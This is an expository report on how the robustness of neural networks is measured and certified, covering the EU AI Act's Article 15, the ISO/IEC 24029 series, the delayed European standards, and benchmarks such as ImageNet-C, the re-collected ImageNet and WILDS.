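# Tests and Metrics for Certifying the Robustness of Neural Networks

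## What robustness means and how a product is approved

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Its developers train it on one set of data and then measure its performance on a test set, usually examples from the same source that they held back from training. Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or somebody alters an image on purpose. To certify robustness is to show, by some agreed test, that the system keeps enough of its performance to go on sale. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be robust. Researchers measure robustness in many ways, from tests on noisy images to mathematical proofs, but there is little agreement on which of them a certifier should accept or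 what score should pass.

A network that detects disease in medical images can do worse on images from outside its own dataset. Sathitratanacheewin and colleagues, in a study summarised in *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, tested a network that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random image of a patient with the disease than to a random image of a patient without it, so guessing would get 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 on images from the network's own dataset and 0.7 on images from outside it, which means the network put about 30 pairs in every 100 in the wrong order instead of 15. Nobody had tampered with the outside images, but they came from somewhere else, and standards for taking X-rays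 vary a good deal from place to place.

The same work cites Harris and colleagues, who found that 80% of published studies on detecting tuberculosis from chest X-rays either used the same databases for training and testing or did not comment on the test databases. For most of these studies, readers therefore cannot tell whether performance would show a similar drop on data from other databases.

### Which performance, and against which changes

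Loosely speaking, a system is robust if small changes in its input cause small changes in its output. This definition can't be tested as it stands. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with two questions: which performance must stay stable, and against which changes?

The right performance measure depends on which mistakes matter. Consider a filter that picks out videos suitable for children. Its precision is the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless, and its recall is the share of all harmless videos that it lets through. If poor picture quality makes the filter perform worse, a loss of precision is worse than a loss of recall, because children then see harmful videos instead of missing a few good ones. For a system that spots shoplifters, recall may well matter more, since a shop may accept false alarms in order to miss few thieves. A provider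 (the AI Act's term for the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its name) therefore has to choose the measure before anyone can test whether it stays stable.

Answering the second question requires a list of perturbations, which are specified changes to the input such as noise, rain or a typing error. The European standards bodies have adopted a technical report on neural networks that defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition literally, and an X-ray classifier does not need to handle photographs of cats. The list therefore has to stay within the intended domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which the provider says the system is meant.

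A little notation makes the gaps easier to see. Let *M* be the chosen measure of performance, *D*₀ the ordinary test conditions, *S* the set of changed conditions that matter, and *δ* the largest loss that is tolerable. The system is robust if

*M*(*D*₀) − *M*(*D*) ≤ *δ* for every *D* in *S*.

The tuberculosis network lost 0.15 of AUC on outside images, so it is robust to that change if *δ* is 0.2 but not if *δ* is 0.05. A certifier must also set a minimum for *M*(*D*), because a network that scores 0.55 everywhere loses nothing but is useless. Replacing "every" with "on average" or "with 99% probability" gives a weaker requirement that is often easier to check.

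Tamponi and colleagues show how much the answers can differ by comparing two classifiers that seem very similar. Both are convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and both look for a disease in medical images.

| | Kidney-cancer classifier | Tuberculosis classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | Shenzhen Hospital, China |
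| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Held-back Shenzhen images, then a US dataset |
| Change under test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Move from Chinese to US patients |
| Measure | AUC before and after; share of attacks that succeed | AUC before and after |

In the kidney-cancer study, the researchers attacked their own network, using an algorithm that searches for a slight change to an image that makes the network give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The researchers also tried two ways of training the network to withstand such images. The tuberculosis researchers left the images unaltered and tested for distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Tamponi and colleagues give no scores for either network, though the tuberculosis design is the same as or very close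 to the one that produced the 0.85 and 0.7 above.

They conclude that small differences in setting lead to very different evaluations, which is true of these two studies. They attribute the difference to context, saying that manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology while a change of population is expected for X-rays. This explanation is less convincing, because a tissue slide also comes from a particular laboratory with its own stains, and a person who can alter a slide image can alter an X-ray file. The kidney-cancer researchers took their test slides from a different institution. It seems at least as likely that each team studied what interested it. That freedom is harmless in research, but in certification it would let a provider choose an evaluation on which its network does well.

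### How a product reaches the EU market

Under EU product law, legislators write requirements in general terms, standards bodies supply the technical detail, the provider or an outside inspector checks the product, and national authorities police it once it is on sale.

The AI Act follows this pattern for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Other systems are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, but only if that law requires a third party to check the product. The Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly through their own approval systems.

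The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the technical detail. CEN and CENELEC, the two that accepted the request for the AI Act, draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The Commission reviews the result, and if it finds that a standard reflects the law, it has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that an authority that doubts the product has to prove it non-compliant. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who uses other means must show that they satisfy the law.

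Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The route depends on the kind of system, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 43* page:

- For stand-alone systems outside biometrics, the provider carries out an internal control. No outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised to carry out such assessments. When the police or the immigration authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes that role.
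- For AI in products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product rules, and the assessment takes in the AI Act's requirements as well. Where those rules let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor, it may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

A 2026 amending regulation clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. The Council of the EU (2026) states in the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, that manufacturers keep their choice of procedure if the product rules allow one.

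These routes determine who first judges a product's robustness. A notified body can refuse the certificate if it finds a provider's tests inadequate. For a program that screens job applications, no notified body checks the tests before sale, whether or not a standard exists, so the provider initially decides what a vague requirement means.

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and keeps the technical documentation for ten years. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), national market surveillance authorities can then demand the documents and the system's logs, and a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The same text requires a new assessment if the system is substantially modified after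 sale. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The requirement is in Article 15 of the Act, which has five paragraphs. The duty of resilience and the rule on feedback loops are both in paragraph 4 of the legal text, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. Commentators sometimes misnumber the paragraphs, and Tamponi and colleagues put the duty of resilience in paragraph 3. The 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording.

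Under the general duty in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system that performs well in its first month but degrades as its surroundings change therefore does not comply.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, working with measurement and benchmarking authorities, to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. It sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to produce a test.

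Paragraph 3, which covers only accuracy, requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. One option is redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan, so a provider could in principle meet part of the duty by adding a second sensor or a human fallback without changing the network. If a system continues to learn after sale, its biased outputs can return as inputs and reinforce the bias. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

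Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must address tampering with the training data (data poisoning), tampering with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

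*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers instead treat natural robustness and adversarial robustness as two branches of one subject, and often measure both on the same network. Under the Act, the tuberculosis test above would count as evidence of robustness and the kidney-cancer test as evidence of cybersecurity. The Commission has accordingly asked for separate standards for robustness and cybersecurity.

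Some cases fit neither heading well. A job applicant who words a CV to score well with a screening program is not clearly a fault in the environment or an attacker. Graffiti on a road sign affects a camera the same way whether or not the painter meant it to. A mathematical proof that no small change to an input can alter the output covers both accidents and attacks, so a provider who had one would presumably submit it under both headings.

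The 2026 amendments widen the separation a little. Under them, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in that law. Previously, only the Cyber Resilience Act contained this rule. Evidence about adversarial examples for such products may therefore be in a general security file, which the engineers who assess robustness may never open.

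The Act sets neither a metric for robustness nor a threshold, which is the value of a metric, fixed before the test, that separates pass from fail. In the notation above, the provider picks *M*, the Act describes *S* only in broad categories such as "errors" and "faults", and *δ* depends on how one interprets "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible". These two phrases set different requirements. Training a network to resist altered images often reduces its accuracy on ordinary ones, so a provider who made a network "as resilient as possible" might have to sell a product that works worse for most customers. "Appropriate" allows a balance, but the legislators left it to the standards to define that balance.

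### When the rules apply

The European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into products a year later. As the first date approached, industry and member states worried that neither companies nor regulators were ready (Pala, 2026). The Council approved the delay on 29 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Its recitals list the late preparation of standards among the reasons for the delay.

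Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Machinery is no longer in the second group. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit particular duties, including those in Article 15.

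A system already on the market before the relevant date has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer's screening program that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design may therefore never have to meet Article 15.

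## What the standards and drafts ask for

As of December 2026, no harmonised standard on robustness exists, so a provider preparing for Article 15 has to work from other texts. The most detailed is the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Parts 1 and 2 are final, and Part 3 is a draft. Following the series is voluntary and brings no presumption of conformity, but the series is still the best guide to what a European standard may contain, because CEN has republished Part 1 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) and the European committee JTC 21 helped to prepare Part 2.

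### Parts 1 and 2 of the ISO/IEC series

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it surveys its subject and sets no requirements. It sorts methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. For a network that looks for faulty parts on a production line, a statistical test would compare its error rate on dimly lit images with its error rate on ordinary ones. A formal method would prove mathematically that no change of brightness within some limit alters the network's output. An empirical method would try the network on the line and rely partly on the inspectors' judgement, so another team might get a different result. According to Part 1, none of these methods covers robustness as a whole, and evaluators usually combine several.

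Part 1 also lays out a workflow. The evaluator states the robustness goals and the metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system meets the goals. If it doesn't, the evaluator returns to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. Repeating steps makes sense for engineers who are still improving a system. In certification, a provider whose network fails could look for a metric on which it passes, so a certifier would have to set the metric before the first test and ask to see the failed attempts.

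Part 1's criterion for statistical tests counts a system as robust if its performance drop from the reference data to the changed data is "sufficiently low", but it gives no threshold. Part 1 also rejects the goal of being "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too loose, since a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. The improved version, given as an example of a well-defined goal, adds that the inputs come from the same domain and refers to a list of error measures, but it also sets no limit on the error.

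Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an International Standard, so it can contain requirements (marked "shall") as well as recommendations (marked "should"). It covers only formal methods. The provider first describes the domain by attributes with clear limits. For a face detector, the domain might be faces that measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and are more than 70% visible. The provider then states a property that the network should have over that domain, and a verification tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

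Part 2 names four properties, which the draft of Part 3 also uses:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A stable classifier still labels a car as a car after a slight rotation of the image.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. A provider can check that a predicted distance, for example, moves by no more than a set amount.
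- **Relevance** ranks the parts of the input by their influence on the output. A person then judges whether the ranking is acceptable. If an X-ray classifier relies on a printed label in the corner of the image, it probably is not.
- **Reachability** concerns a network that controls something, such as a vehicle. The provider checks whether the vehicle can get into a given set of states, such as a collision.

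A note on sensitivity in Part 2 seems to contain a mistake. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output in response to an informative change in the input, which contradicts the definition it accompanies.

A stability criterion has to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property, and it has to hold across the whole domain. This is stricter than testing a set of examples, but the domain may be very small. Most proofs are local, so they start from one test input. In Part 2's example, the provider proves that every rotation of one car image within 5 degrees still gets the label "car". The proof does not cover other images. The 5 degrees is only an illustration, and a provider who proved stability up to 1 degree would also have stated a domain and a property. Global properties cover all possible inputs. They are easier to state where each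 input has a plain meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions, than for photographs, where a single pixel means little.

### The draft of Part 3

Statistical methods are the most common way of assessing robustness, so Part 3 is the part that most providers would use. The project began in August 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the project record of the German standards institute DIN. ISO/IEC circulated the draft in December 2025 under the same main title as Part 2. National bodies could vote on it until 27 April 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In June ISO listed the draft at stage 40.60, which marks the close of voting. There is no public sign of a later stage, so the draft's contents may still change.

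Under the draft, the provider must document the intended domain and state whether a test concerns conditions inside or outside it. One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, whose domain includes background noise and rare technical words but not Austrian German. A test on Austrian speakers informs users without committing the provider to support Austrian German. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs can also affect performance. For example, if a recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women mishears 15% of men's words and 5% of women's, its overall error rises from 10% to 13% when 80% of the actual speakers are men.

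The draft sets out duties for each stage of a system's life, and additional duties for networks that keep learning after release.

| Stage | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them | Derive the perturbations from the intended domain and describe their type, variability and intensity |
| Design and development | Describe the data in order to define the tests and thresholds; set new thresholds if new risks appear | |
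| Verification and validation | Cover the domain as far as possible; test each part against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of the test data independent of the training data |
| Deployment | Where applicable, take account of changes in arithmetic and in the order of calculation | Check that a move to other hardware or software does not break the thresholds |
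| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds, as often as the risk demands | |
| Continuous learning | Test the updated network on both the new and the previous kind of data; keep the records | |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original validation and the later checks; document changes in the network and the domain | Test on data that represent current use |
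| Retirement | | Carry out a final assessment |

The duties during operation go further than a single test before sale, and they fit Article 15's demand for consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. The rule on thresholds is weaker than it looks, because a provider may leave the threshold open at inception and set it during development, after measuring a baseline. The provider still sets it before the formal test, but by then has a good idea of what the network can pass.

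The draft groups the measures into five families. For three of them, the provider must set a threshold before the assessment. The other two have no pass mark, and the draft recommends them only for comparing models.

| Family | What the evaluator measures | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference between the scores on ordinary and changed data | The provider |
| Targeted tests | Share of test cases that fail under a chosen perturbation | The provider |
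| Separability | Estimated size of the smallest change that could alter the output | Nobody; for comparison only |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the network violates the property | The provider |
| Curvature | How simple or curved the shape formed by the network's outputs is | Nobody; for comparison only |

A targeted test suits a perturbation that the provider understands well enough to produce on demand. The draft borrows examples from CheckList, a method for testing language systems. The evaluator swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and counts how often the output changes. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares two outputs, so a network can pass while giving the same wrong answer both times.

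Suppose the network changes its output for 30 of 1,000 messages, a failure rate of 3%. A provider who had set the threshold at 5% could call the network robust, while one who had set it at 2% could not, though both had followed the draft. Each would have to base its threshold on the "task, domain, specific use case and context", existing knowledge and good practice. An assessor could reject a careless justification, but would have no published figure to compare the threshold with.

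Separability is based on the margin *m* by which the leading label is ahead of the runner-up. If a unit of change in the input can shrink that margin by at most *L*, then no change smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the label. The evaluator estimates *L* from samples, so the result is not a proof. Such measures could help a provider check that an updated network is no worse than the version that passed, but they cannot show that the first version was good enough.

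For the reliability family, the evaluator searches for rare failures by simulation and compares their estimated probability with a critical value. The draft adds two measures of the network's own uncertainty to this family. One is entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The other is how much the network's answers vary when the evaluator switches off random parts of it. Low values of either measure are doubtful evidence of robustness, since a network can be confident in a wrong answer or give the same wrong answer each time.

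The draft acknowledges that judgements of relevance are subjective and apply to one input at a time, so generalising from them can amplify an assessor's bias. For reachability, it acknowledges that the evaluator may miss the sequence of steps that leads to a dangerous state, and it recommends statistical methods only where the space of outputs is small.

The rules on data may prove harder to follow than the rules on metrics. For performance-drop tests, evaluators typically use two datasets, one for normal and one for abnormal conditions, and the main difference between them must be the change under test. This requirement would be hard to meet in the tuberculosis study that moved from images taken in Shenzhen to American ones. The aim was to test a change of patients, but two hospital collections probably also differ in their scanners and in how doctors labelled the images. A cleaner design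 uses pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, such as the same recording with and without noise, but such pairs are impossible to make for a change of patient population.

A provider can also achieve robustness by organisational means, such as having the system hand over to an operator when it receives unfamiliar input. The evaluator then tests how reliably the system detects such input. This approach matches the fail-safe plan option in Article 15 and may be easier when the network can't be made stable.

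### The European standard on robustness

The Commission adopted its first standardisation request for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In 2025 it replaced that request with a new one, due in August 2026, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. The 2023 request lists accuracy and robustness separately, as the sixth and seventh of its ten items, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, StandICT.eu's call for experts to join the drafting.

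JTC 21 first planned to cover the two together. Its standard EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", began as one project in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. By 2025 the committee had divided it into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. In late January 2026 the working group dealt with the last objections to the text of Part 2. ETUC reported in February that the group was about to send the final version to the Commission before the public enquiry, when national members comment and vote.

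The plan then changed. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness. StandICT.eu now lists accuracy as Part 4, and on 4 August DIN opened a record for Part 5, "Robustness". In mid-November, DIN's entry for Part 2 still had the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary described transparency. The draft dated January 2027 under that title is therefore probably about transparency.

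These records give no reason for the split. The most likely one is the structure of the Commission's request, because the five parts now match items 3 to 7 one for one. The Commission could then assess and cite each part separately, and a dispute over robustness would not delay the text on logging. Another possible reason is that the Commission objected to the joint text when it saw it in early 2026.

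In late August, the record of Part 5 listed a start date and a working group but no draft. The working group presumably still has the January text, so it need not start over. Outsiders can't easily judge that text because confidentiality rules cover all ongoing standards projects. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these texts (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders may have little to read on robustness until the enquiry opens.

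EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process, gives an idea of the timing. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider runs its work. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up their AI work as an exceptional and temporary measure, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry on EN 18286 would start within weeks. The draft failed because too few national members voted for it and they represented too small a share of the population. The committee also received 1,288 comments. After revision, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea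 publica la primera norma armonizada*.

This took about a year from the opening of the enquiry, with the accelerated procedure and one failed vote. At the same pace, a robustness standard would have to enter enquiry around the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before 2 December 2027, when Article 15 begins to apply to stand-alone systems. That schedule looks tight because no draft is on record.

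### The neighbouring texts

A provider who follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The presumption does not extend to Article 15, so even a provider who follows the standard in full must still prove that its network is robust.

For image systems, the relevant draft is prEN 18281 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which CEN-CENELEC put out for enquiry in March (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It defines about forty metrics and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects or estimating depth. One is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. These metrics measure accuracy at one point in time, under defined test conditions. The draft allows them as inputs to a robustness assessment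 but says that they do not guarantee stable performance by themselves. In the notation of the previous section, prEN 18281 offers choices for *M*, the measure of performance, and leaves *S* and *δ* to another standard. It refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for these, although that is now the part on transparency.

The cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, which went to draft in June 2026, covers deliberate attacks. Its summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the same attacks and flaws as Article 15 and says the standard will give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. The ISO/IEC draft instead counts resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness and names standard attack methods for testing it. A provider who follows Part 3 will therefore produce one file of results and may have to split it, putting the noise tests under EN 18229-5 and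 the attacks under EN 18282.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to robustness for providers. National guidance like this can help providers choose and document their tests, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### One general standard or many specific ones

A disagreement over how specific a robustness standard should be is behind the delays. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, argued for a small number of general standards. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* accepts that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and says the standard should instead set the criteria for choosing measures and the conditions under which providers test. Requirements for particular sectors or types of system can be added where necessary.

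A general standard has several advantages. The high-risk rules cover CV screeners, medical scanners and border-control systems, and some future products will fit no category that a committee has foreseen. Such a standard gives all of them a route to the presumption of conformity. It also gives assessors a single vocabulary and goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests. JTC 21 already had 37 standardisation activities in 2024, and two and a half years after opening the trustworthiness project, it has no public draft on robustness. If one general standard takes this long, separate standards for dozens of fields would take far longer, leaving providers in the last fields with nothing to follow in the meantime.

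Tamponi and colleagues want domain-specific standards. The evaluations of both their medical classifiers would satisfy a general text that requires "relevant" perturbations, even though those evaluations were different. Part 3 strengthens their case because it is a careful general text on this subject and still leaves the provider to choose the measure, the perturbations and the threshold. If a European standard were written this way, a provider could follow it for a stand-alone system that no outside body assesses, and the law would presume the system robust based on choices that nobody else had checked. The JRC brief warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, and a threshold based on "context" fits that description.

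The disagreement depends largely on whether general criteria can lead competent people to the same test. Standards bodies could find out by giving two laboratories the same network and criteria, then comparing the perturbations and limits each one picks. A general standard would be enough if the choices agreed, but if they differed widely, even thorough documentation would not make the results comparable.

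The two approaches can also be combined. The duties to fix a threshold before the test, to test combinations of perturbations and to repeat the tests in use belong in a general text, because they apply equally well to a CV screener and an X-ray classifier. The list of perturbations should be specific to each sector, because radiologists, unlike a general AI committee, know which differences between scanners occur in practice. The JRC's exception for sector requirements leaves room for such lists, whether or not they also set the limits a network has to meet.

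## Tests on altered and shifted data

The most common robustness test measures how much performance drops when a model is tested on changed data instead of ordinary data. It is also the simplest test for a provider to run under the draft of Part 3. The evaluator can alter the ordinary test set, for example by adding noise to photographs, or collect new data from another hospital, country or year. Altered data cost little to produce, and the evaluator knows exactly what changed. New data are closer to what a product will process in use, but they usually differ from the ordinary data in several ways at once.

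### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of altered images. The originals are test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a network has to sort into 1,000 classes. Programs damage each test image in 15 ways, which fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation or heavy compression. Each type of damage has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of every test image. Developers are not supposed to train their networks on these corruptions.

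Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If *E*(*s*,*c*) is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *A*(*s*,*c*) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = [*E*(1,*c*) + … + *E*(5,*c*)] / [*A*(1,*c*) + … + *A*(5,*c*)]

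and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. Suppose a network gets 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60% of foggy images wrong at the five levels, and AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The corruption error for fog is then 215/350, or 61%. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has an mCE of 76.7%, with 57% on brightness and 89% on blur from frosted glass.

The mCE has two drawbacks for a certifier. It is a ratio to another network's errors, so it doesn't show how often a product will fail. It also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so snow counts for a fifteenth of the score even if the product is a camera inside a warehouse. The raw error rates are more useful once the evaluator has removed the corruptions outside the intended domain.

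ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of undamaged images and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. If damage had raised both error rates in proportion, ResNet-50's mCE would also be about 55%, but it is 77%. Hendrycks and Dietterich account for this with a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged images before dividing by AlexNet's result. By that measure, robustness seems to have declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet, even though ResNet makes fewer mistakes on damaged images.

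### Shifts that nobody designed

One way to study natural change in data is to build a second test set by the same method as the first. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the researchers collected new pictures from about the same period on Flickr, the photo site that the ImageNet team had used, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Networks lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Random variation in which images were chosen explains a difference of about one point at most.

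Newer networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned newer networks to the old test images over the years. Recht and colleagues found a better explanation in how the images were selected. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. A slight difference in selection, which they had tried hard to avoid, had therefore lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. If a provider and an assessor each collect an "ordinary" test set in good faith, their results could differ by more than any limit on accuracy loss they are likely to agree on.

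Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered ten datasets in which the change comes from ordinary use. Six of them give an idea of the range:

| Task | What changes | Ordinary score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital not in the training data | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detect toxic online comments | From the average to the worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
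| Classify land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predict star ratings from product reviews | New reviewers, scored at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Find wheat heads in photographs | From European to North American fields | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Complete program code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The table can't show how often a change does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others with small ones, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. The tumour result also varied a lot between networks trained with the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a provider who retrains a network can't assume the old result still holds.

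Special training does not reliably help either. Koh and colleagues tried three methods that use information about the source of each example. One raised the worst-group score on toxic comments from 56% to 70%, but on most of the other tasks the methods made no difference or made results worse.

Their most useful point for certification concerns how to measure the ordinary score. Wheat is harder to detect where it grows densely, so a network might do worse on North American fields even if it had trained on them. Comparing its scores on European and North American test images would then exaggerate the effect of moving to a new continent. Koh and colleagues prefer to train a second network on a mixture of both kinds of field and test both networks on the same North American images, so that only the training data differ. The wheat scores in the table come from this design. An outside assessor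 can't easily copy it, because it requires labelled data from the new setting and the means to train another network. Most assessors will have to compare one network's scores on the two sets of images and allow for differences in difficulty.

### Whether artificial damage predicts natural change

If networks that do well on artificial noise also did well on data from new hospitals, a certifier could rely on the noise test, which is easier to run. Checking this takes care because better networks tend to do better on all data, so a high score on changed data may only reflect a high score on ordinary data.

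Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness, the accuracy on changed data beyond what one would expect from the network's ordinary accuracy:

*ρ* = acc₂ − *β*(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on ordinary data, acc₂ is the accuracy on changed data, and *β* is the baseline that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The baseline comes from a straight line fitted to 78 standard networks on the logit scale, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Recht and colleagues give a simpler line, in which a network's accuracy on their new images is about 1.11 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points. A network that scores 80% on the old images should therefore score 68.6% on the new ones. If it scores 71%,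 its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Among the networks not trained in the standard way, effective robustness on artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet, so the corruption results accounted for only about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. Certain corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, correlated more strongly than the average over all corruptions, but networks trained on them gained little on the natural shifts.

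Only larger and more varied training data helped against several natural shifts, and on the re-collected ImageNet it cut the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best. However, networks trained on images with heavy artificial distortion beat the baseline by 11.2 points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

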